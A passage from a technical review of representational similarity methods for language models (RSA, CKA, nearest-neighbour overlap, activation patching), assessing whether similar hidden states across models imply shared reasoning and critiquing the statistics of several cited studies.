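where ū and v̄ are weighted averages. When all weights are equal, this is ordinary RSA. In neighbourhood-weighted RSA, w is 1 if either sentence is among the other's k nearest in either model, and 0 otherwise.

On 10,000 sentences from the web, ordinary RSA averaged about 0.53. It was about 0.31 when the comparison included only each sentence's 2,000 nearest neighbours, and about 0.10 with only the nearest 50 (0.5% of the set). Wu and Khosla conclude that the models arrange the sentences similarly overall, but much less similarly within each neighbourhood.

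Part of this drop comes from how the method selects pairs. Suppose two models are unrelated. Half of the selected pairs are then close in the first model but at random distances in the second, and the other half are the reverse. If the ranks are spread evenly, the correlation across these pairs is about −0.6. A score of 0.10 could therefore be well above chance for such small neighbourhoods. Shuffling the pairing would show how far above chance it is.

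Wu and Khosla also tried weights that decline smoothly with distance and favour pairs that are close in both models. These weights don't push the scores of unrelated models below zero, and the drop still appeared. But any method that concentrates on short distances narrows the range of ranks, which lowers a correlation. If the models disagree equally at all distances and the selected pairs cover a fifth of the usual spread, a correlation of 0.53 falls to about 0.12. The low local score therefore doesn't show that models disagree more about similar sentences than about dissimilar ones.

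Another of their experiments supports this caution. They had a language model write 150 groups of 50 sentences, where the sentences in each group had the same meaning but different wording. RSA averaged 0.50 within these groups and 0.48 across sentences from different groups. It was lower, at 0.33, for groups whose sentences shared only their grammatical form. So agreement needn't drop when people choose similar sentences by meaning instead of by measured distance.

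The mix of models matters too. Half of the 16 are encoders such as BERT, which read a whole text at once, while the other half process text from left to right. If the study compared all 16, 64 of the 120 pairs combined the two types. Koepke and colleagues compared six language models on descriptions of pictures within a single category, such as one breed of dog, and found RSA between 0.94 and 0.98. The texts and layers also differed between the two studies, so the mix of models may explain only part of the gap.

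### Who the neighbours are and how far away they are

The results on local structure seem to conflict. Gröger and colleagues found that agreement on neighbours remained after calibration, while Wu and Khosla found little agreement on the nearest sentences. Neighbourhood size can't explain the difference, because the neighbourhoods were about 1% of the inputs in one study and 0.5% in the other.

Gröger and colleagues asked whether agreement rises as models become more capable, whereas Wu and Khosla measured how high it is at different distances. Agreement on neighbours can rise with capability and still be low. The scores also measure different things, so two models can share neighbours and still get a low weighted RSA. Suppose a sentence has the same three nearest neighbours in two models, at distances 1, 2 and 3 in one and 3, 2 and 1 in the other. With k = 3, the sentence has a perfect mKNN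 score even though the order of its distances is reversed.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, tested this distinction directly, using the same 204 pairs of vision and language models. They started with mKNN and then reduced the credit for a shared neighbour if the two models placed it at different distances. After putting the distances on a common scale, they gave each shared neighbour the weight

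exp(−|ln(distance in model A / distance in model B)| / t).

A smaller t makes the test stricter. For a neighbour that is 10% farther away in one model, the weight is 0.91 at t = 1, 0.39 at t = 0.1 and almost 0 at t = 0.01. The average calibrated score fell to 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of its original value at these three settings, and its rise with model capability flattened. The models therefore matched much more reliably in their neighbours than in their exact distances.

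You and colleagues also tested whether this held for the overall arrangement. For each model, they built a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counted the links that two models had in common. After calibration, this score also rose with capability, and stricter distance requirements weakened it at nearly the same rate. They conclude that the distinction between which inputs are related and how far apart they are matters more than the distinction between local and global structure.

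The first part of this conclusion is better supported than the second. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so comparing trees partly repeats mKNN with k = 1. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models were these nearest-neighbour links. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but with no clear trend as models grew. The overlap with mKNN also helps explain why the tree score and mKNN were almost perfectly correlated (0.968) across the 204 pairs.

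Shared neighbours are a more realistic goal than matching distances when comparing language-model instances. If two models place a reply near the same other replies, they may be grouping replies in a similar way. A distance cutoff set on one model has no clear meaning in another.

### Which changes of meaning lower the score

A high score still doesn't show which features of the text the models represent alike. Wu and Khosla test this with a method they call counterfactual RSA, which changes the sentences for only one model. The first model's distances are between original sentences i and j, while the second model's are between original sentence i and the altered version of sentence j. If the score stays the same, the alteration barely affected the arrangement that the models share.

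They used 750 pairs of sentences for each type of change. Changing the logic had by far the largest effect. When "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" became "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel", and the other sentences changed in similar ways, RSA fell from 0.43 to 0.18. Three other types of change made almost no difference:

- swapping roles, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president"
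- rearranging clauses, so that a team recruits an athlete in one version and the athlete joins the team in the other
- reversing the order of two events

This doesn't prove that models ignore who advised whom. Swapping the roles may shift a sentence's hidden state by a small but consistent amount. A probe could detect that shift, but it would hardly affect a score computed over hundreds of sentences on different subjects. Two models could therefore disagree about who advised whom in every sentence and still get almost the same RSA score as two models that agreed.

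The effect of logic may also come partly from wording, because "nobody" and "a person" are different words, while the role swap only reorders the same words. Wu and Khosla point out that the effect grew through the middle layers, which suggests that vocabulary isn't the only cause. They also acknowledge that their changes may alter several properties at once.

Wording alone can't explain all of the agreement. In another test, the second model read a different version of each sentence.

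| What the second model reads | RSA |
|---|---|
| The same sentence | 0.47 |
| A paraphrase | 0.44 |
| The same words in random order | 0.22 |
| Mainly the content words, in random order | 0.21 |

Paraphrasing the sentences, which changes many words but keeps the meaning, lowered the score only slightly, while shuffling their words cut it by more than half. In the first layer, however, shuffled sentences matched the originals better than paraphrases did, so early layers seem to reflect mainly which words are present.

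Models also agree to some extent on meaningless text. Wu and Khosla gave both models the same lists of invented words, and RSA was still 0.31, compared with 0.38 for lists of real words. Since the invented lists have no meaning, some of the agreement on ordinary sentences probably also comes from features such as length and spelling. A comparison between two instances could include such lists as a second baseline, to measure how much the models agree when the text has no meaning. The first baseline, shuffling the pairing, measures the score that unrelated arrangements would get.

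## Do similar representations mean shared reasoning?

A similarity score far above its null baseline may not be evidence of shared reasoning, because it measures where hidden states lie, not how later layers use them. It can also be wrong to infer different reasoning from a low score, since models that compute the same thing can have very different hidden states. Both problems occur even in networks simple enough to analyse completely.

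### The same function with different hidden states

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied two-layer networks with no nonlinear steps. The first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden state h, and the second multiplies h by W₂ to get the output. As in the last step of a language model, the second layer can undo any invertible matrix Q applied to h, so replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden state to Qh but leaves the output the same.

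Suppose that, for the four texts about seats and baking from the comparison of CKA and RSA, the second layer adds the first number of the state to twice the second number. If Q multiplies the second number by 4, the new second layer undoes this by adding the first number to half the rescaled second number.

| Text | Original state | Output | Stretched state | Output | Original state, different second layer |
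|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theatre seats | (3, 1) | 5 | (3, 4) | 5 | 1 |
| Cinema seats | (3, −1) | 1 | (3, −4) | 1 | 5 |
| Baking a cake | (−3, 1) | −1 | (−3, 4) | −1 | −5 |
| Baking bread | (−3, −1) | −5 | (−3, −4) | −5 | −1 |

The original and stretched networks give the same output for every possible input, although the CKA between their states is only 0.58. In the last column, the network has the same states as the original, so every similarity score is perfect, but its second layer now subtracts twice the second number, which changes all four outputs.

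Two instances with the same weights also have the same later layers, so the reverse case can't arise between them in this pure form. If their states matched exactly at every position of one layer, their next-token probabilities would match too. In practice the states are only similar, and a small difference can lead to different answers.

Nonlinear networks can also give the same answers with different hidden activations. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered its hidden activations for 1,024 images until a plot of them looked like two elephants, without changing the predicted digit for any training image. A simpler method is to add neurons whose outgoing weights are zero. These neurons have no effect on the output, but their activations still count towards a similarity score.

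An important exception is networks that minimise the expected damage from small, suitably scaled random errors in their weights. These networks must all arrange their inputs in the same way, apart from rotations and reflections, so RSA between them reflects their function. The expected damage grows with the sum of the squared hidden states and the squared second-layer weights. This sum is 45 for the original network in the table and about 101 for the stretched one, so the stretched one is more easily damaged by these errors. Neither resistance to noisy inputs nor good performance on new data forces networks to share an arrangement.

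Ordinary training may push real models towards such solutions by favouring small weights, but Braun and colleagues warn against assuming this without a specific justification.

### Nearly equal outputs, unrelated states

A language model scores each token by multiplying its last hidden state by a vector for that token. If two models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, then under mild conditions a linear map turns one model's last hidden states into the other's. Real models rarely match exactly, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee this relationship.

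A two-dimensional example shows the idea of the proof. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens, "cat", "dog", "lorry" and "car", whose vectors have length ρ and point east, north, west and south. When the model predicts "cat", its hidden state has length 1 and points east, and likewise for the other tokens. A second model is the same except that the vectors for "dog" and "lorry" are swapped, as are the hidden states that predict them.

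With ρ = 3, both models give the expected token a probability of 91% and differ only in how they divide the other 9%. After "cat", the first model's next most likely tokens are "dog" and "car", and the second model's are "lorry" and "car". With ρ = 10, the expected token gets 99.99%, so the models can differ only in how they divide the remaining 0.01%. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the gap between two sets of probabilities, falls from 0.13 to 0.0005. Yet each model's hidden states are the same at both values of ρ, and no linear map turns one model's states into the other's.

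Nielsen and colleagues also compared image classifiers whose hidden states had only two numbers. In one training run, the "truck" images lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another between "automobile" and "horse". The two classifiers performed almost equally well despite these different arrangements, but the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their output probabilities were not nearly equal. In a separate artificial task, wider networks learned more similar representations, so two-number states may exaggerate how much representations differ.

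The group also found a stricter measure of the gap between outputs that does limit how dissimilar the states can be. It compares log-probabilities, so unlikely tokens count as well. If this gap is ε and each state has M numbers, the dissimilarity is at most 2Mε, on a scale where 1 means unrelated. For a model with 8,192 numbers per state, the limit is informative only if ε is below about 0.00006. Two language models that nearly always agree could therefore still have very different final states, and the large distance between those states would wrongly suggest that the models disagree.

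### Sixteen models on 800 problems

The proofs show what can happen but don't establish how often it does. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) looked for a gap between representational similarity and shared reasoning in 16 language models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used 200 problems from each of GSM8K, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. They took hidden states at the last prompt token and averaged CKA over all 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models.

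| Comparison | CKA |
|---|---|
| Hard problems (at most 4 of 14 models correct) | 0.897 |
| Easy problems (at least 10 of 14 correct) | 0.830 |
| Problems on which a pair gives different answers | 0.951 |
| Problems on which a pair gives the same answer | 0.906 |
| Layers before the "decision" | 0.875 |
| Layers after the "decision" | 0.274 |

The "decision" is the first layer where a probe predicts better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. Usama and Chang conclude that the models share a way of processing inputs but not a way of reasoning. The gap between hard and easy problems stayed about the same when they added two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters.

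Mathematics was the exception. On GSM8K, CKA was 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct procedures, so models that succeed must work alike, but they acknowledge proposing this explanation after seeing the result.

### Problems with the scores

Usama and Chang took the hidden states before the models had written anything. On grade-school maths problems, a model usually writes several steps before it answers. The study therefore compares how models represent a question, and it can't show whether the reasoning they go on to write is the same or different.

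The scores also lack a null baseline. The hard group has 201 problems and the easy group 224, while each hidden state has thousands of numbers. Independent random vectors of 4,096 numbers would have a CKA of about 0.95 in both groups, higher than either measured score. The baseline for real hidden states is lower, but finding how far 0.897 is above it requires shuffling the pairing and recomputing CKA.

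The difference in group size does not explain the gap between hard and easy problems, because it changes the random score by only 0.005. In four models without instruction tuning, the easy group was smaller, which should have raised its score, yet hard problems still scored higher (0.962 against 0.827). The overlap in nearest neighbours, which has a baseline of only about 0.02, was also higher for hard problems (0.645 against 0.584). However, Usama and Chang give the same two figures for five neighbours and for ten, so at least one pair is probably a mistake.

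Much of the overall CKA gap of 0.067 between hard and easy problems may come from the mix of benchmarks in each group. Within single benchmarks, CKA was higher for hard problems than for easy ones by 0.110 on ARC-Challenge, 0.084 on TruthfulQA and 0.007 on HellaSwag, but lower by 0.122 on GSM8K. These differences average about 0.02, less than a third of the overall gap. Any two models can distinguish a maths problem from a story, so a group that mixes benchmarks more evenly can have a higher CKA for that reason alone.

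The comparison of same and different answers is weaker still, because the sizes of these groups vary from pair to pair. If two models agreed on 600 problems and disagreed on 200, random vectors would score 0.87 on the first group and 0.95 on the second, a larger difference than the one in the table. So the table doesn't show that models are more alike when they disagree, but it doesn't support the opposite idea either. Similarity between an agent's repeated runs also did not predict matching answers.

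The split between layers depends on what the probe detects. Some benchmarks are easier than others, so a probe can beat chance by recognising the benchmark, perhaps long before the model settles on an answer. Elsewhere, Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.944 for middle layers and 0.917 for deep ones, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the "decision". Even a real drop in CKA in the last layers might only mean the models were about to begin their replies with different words.

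Usama and Chang propose that hard problems spread a model's attention more evenly over the prompt, which makes different models' states more alike. In six models, attention was more even on problems that fewer models solved, with correlations of −0.41 to −0.48. But their measure of evenness, entropy, also tends to rise with the length of the prompt. Perfectly even attention has an entropy of 4.6 over 100 tokens and 5.3 over 200, so the same correlation could appear if harder problems tend to be longer.

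The most useful result is the comparison with untrained models. Models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, against 0.612 for trained ones. Width alone can't explain the untrained models' high score, because they also shared 59% of their nearest neighbours, where chance is under 1%. Even a random network tends to produce similar states for texts that share words. A high score between two trained models may therefore reflect only that both were given the same text.

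### Information that is present but unused

A probe can show that hidden states contain some information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers remove the information, a step called ablation, and see whether the output changes. Usama and Chang used both probing and ablation.

Usama and Chang trained a probe on one model's hidden states to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then tested it on another model's states and answers. It was right 66% of the time. Always guessing the more common outcome would be right 62.9% of the time, so the probe added about 3 percentage points. It may have done so by recognising kinds of problem that most models find hard. It is also unclear how the probe could work on a second model, because a probe has one weight for each number in the hidden state, and Usama and Chang describe no method for matching models whose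 hidden states have different axes and widths.

For the ablation, they removed the probe's direction from the hidden states. In the simplest case, with a single direction u of length 1, this means computing

h′ = h − (h·u)u.

If h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), removing the component of h along u gives h′ = (0, 4). This removal changed 1.5% of predictions, or about one of 70, on the five problems that all 14 models had solved. In a larger test on eight models, with 60 to 100 problems each, it changed 5.5%.

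Usama and Chang infer that most of the similarity between models plays no part in producing answers. But the ablation left nearly everything that CKA measures in place, so it supports a much narrower claim, that removing one small part of the states rarely changes a correct answer. Usama and Chang don't report the effect of removing a random direction, so it's unclear whether 5.5% is large or small. Later layers might also have rebuilt what was removed, and a direction that predicts mistakes may not help to compute the answer.

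These objections don't undermine the general warning that high similarity is not evidence of shared reasoning, since untrained models have it too. Supporting the stronger claims, that models are most alike where they fail and that they diverge after they reach a decision, would require shuffled baselines, groups with the same mix of benchmarks, and hidden states from the reasoning itself.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) has a clearer case of models representing information but not using it properly in their answers. Laubrock asked six open models and their post-trained versions, which had been trained further to act as assistants, to judge whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Sensitivity was scored on a scale where 0 means no ability to tell the two apart and a negative score means ranking them the wrong way round. Probes on the hidden states had a median of 1.35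 for chat messages and 2.66 for newspaper articles. The models' own answers often scored near zero or below, and the post-trained Qwen3-8B scored −1.01 on the newspaper articles. A classifier that used only word frequencies did at least as well as the probes, so the evidence was plain in the text.

### What a causal test would need

A test of shared reasoning has to show that two instances use the same intermediate results in the same way. Activation patching can show this. A researcher saves a hidden state from one run and inserts it in place of a state in another run, which then continues as normal. For example, *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) moves states from a run that reasons step by step into one that answers the same question directly. Nothing else changes, so any change in the answer comes from the inserted state.

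But if the second run gives the first run's answer, the inserted state may have contained that answer. To rule this out, we must choose the two problems so that a shared method predicts an answer neither run gave originally. Suppose instance A solves the theatre question by finding the number of open rows: 12 − 4 = 8, and 8 × 15 = 120. Instance D gets a version with 5 closed rows and 20 seats per row, and correctly answers 140. We then replace D's state for the number of open rows with A's. If D uses the number of open rows as A does, it should now answer 8 × 20 = 160. If D instead subtracts the closed seats from the total (240 − 100 = 140), it doesn't need the number of open rows, so the replacement should not produce 160.

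Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps, across many pairs of problems, that lead to the predicted answer. The prediction must be specific, because almost any damage to a run can change its answer. The main criterion in *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) is that the swap must produce the result that follows from the inserted value, not just make the model perform worse.

Another control, used in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), is to insert a state from an unrelated question. If that also helps, at least part of the effect comes from a general signal that supports reasoning, not from the particular number.

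The test also has to be able to detect real differences. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, searched five small models for the circuits, or sets of internal connections, that copy a token from earlier in a sequence. The circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, but each also worked on the other kind of token, and internal states were interchangeable when swapped. As a check, the group trained small models to copy under one cue and recall a memorised answer under another. In those models, their methods found different circuits that did different things. Without that check, the finding of a single mechanism could have come from a test that never finds differences.

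### Exchanges between runs and between versions

The simplest way to swap hidden states uses one model and two contexts. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) compared a model's states for one word in two sentences, such as "mouse" for the animal and for the computer device. In Qwen2.5-32B, the median cosine distance for words with unrelated meanings rose from 0.38 in early layers to 0.63 in the middle, then fell to 0.42 in late layers, but the difference between the next-token predictions kept growing through the final layers. When the researchers swapped the late-layer states between the two sentences, about 95% of the top ten predicted tokens matched those of the sentence the state came from.

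The 95% is less striking than it looks, since the last layer's state alone determines the next token. Some of the sentences are also unsuitable. In "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", the states at "bank" must be identical because the clue to its meaning comes afterwards. Neither point affects the main lesson that, even within one model, states can move closer together while the predictions made from them move apart.

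Laubrock swapped hidden states between two versions of Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter model, one from before and one from after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The fine-tuning had made Apertus worse at recognising AI-written textbook summaries. Laubrock made the swaps at layer 16 of 32, either at the tokens of the text or at those of the question after it. The table shows the resulting sensitivity.

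| Version answering | No exchange | Text states from the other version | Question states from the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | +0.43 | +0.43 | −0.42 |
| Fine-tuned model | −0.04 | −0.11 | +0.41 |

The text states were interchangeable at this layer, so the whole difference between the versions came from the question states. In a second model, OLMo 2, the same exchange also moved each version's score to the other's level or beyond. Comparing only the text states would have made the versions look nearly identical, with a CKA of at least 0.97, although Laubrock warns that CKA is biased upwards with 238 texts and about 4,000 numbers per state.

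In Apertus, however, exchanging the text states at layers 6 to 12 did transfer part of the difference, so the layer matters. Some exchanges also overshot the other model's score. With the fine-tuned model's question states, the base model scored −0.42, far below the fine-tuned model's −0.04. The experiment shows where two versions of a model differ, but it can't show that they reason alike, because it doesn't use a proposed reasoning method to predict individual answers.

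*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the theatre test. It exchanged states between training stages of a model on arithmetic problems that differed in whether a 1 had to be carried, and predicted which digit of the answer should change. The other digits stayed the same in 92.2% of cases, but the target digit didn't change reliably enough, and the exchange failed the study's preset criteria. One possible reason is that the carry is spread over several tokens or layers. A failed exchange is therefore weak evidence that two instances reason differently.

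### Exchanges between unrelated models

To compare the hidden states of unrelated models, researchers first need a map between the models' axes, and a flexible map can create much of the match itself. In stitching, they learn a one-way map that turns the first model's state into one the second model can use. Grant (2025) points out in *Model Alignment Search* that this map needs to produce only one workable state for each outcome, so stitching can succeed even if the models perform the task differently.

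Grant's own method learns a rotation of each model's hidden states and swaps only some of the rotated numbers. It tests swaps between models in both directions and within each model, and reports the worst result. The main tests used small networks that were given up to 20 items and had to produce one response token per item. Some were recurrent networks, which carry a single state from one step to the next, and others were two-layer transformers. All were more than 99.99% accurate.

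The recurrent networks and transformers gave the same answers, and CKA and RSA suggested that their hidden states were similar, but exchanges between the two types mostly failed. Earlier work explains the failures by showing that the networks use different procedures. The recurrent networks keep a running count, while the transformers work out the count again at each step.

Grant knew about these procedures in advance, which makes the failed exchange easier to interpret. If a transformer counts again from the earlier tokens, replacing its state at one position might fail even when the replacement comes from an identical transformer. Researchers who exchange states between different models should therefore also exchange them between copies that are certain to work the same way.

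### When similarity can identify a method

Similarity scores can help researchers tell whether two models use different methods if they know how much the scores vary among models that use the same method. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) make variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then check whether each variant is more similar to its original or to the other model. If the variants are always more similar to their originals, their score is 0. If the variants are just as often more similar to the other model, the score is 1, and similarity gives no reason to think that the models use different methods.

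They tested this on a task with known methods, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and turned each into 100 networks with different weights and architectures. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Networks built from the same program got high scores, while the average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

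The evidence from real language models is less clear. On sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier studies had found that the families use different circuits for this task. But the families also differ in training data and design, which may explain the low score between them. To make the variants, Sun and Toneva also needed to know from causal experiments which parts of each model matter for the task.
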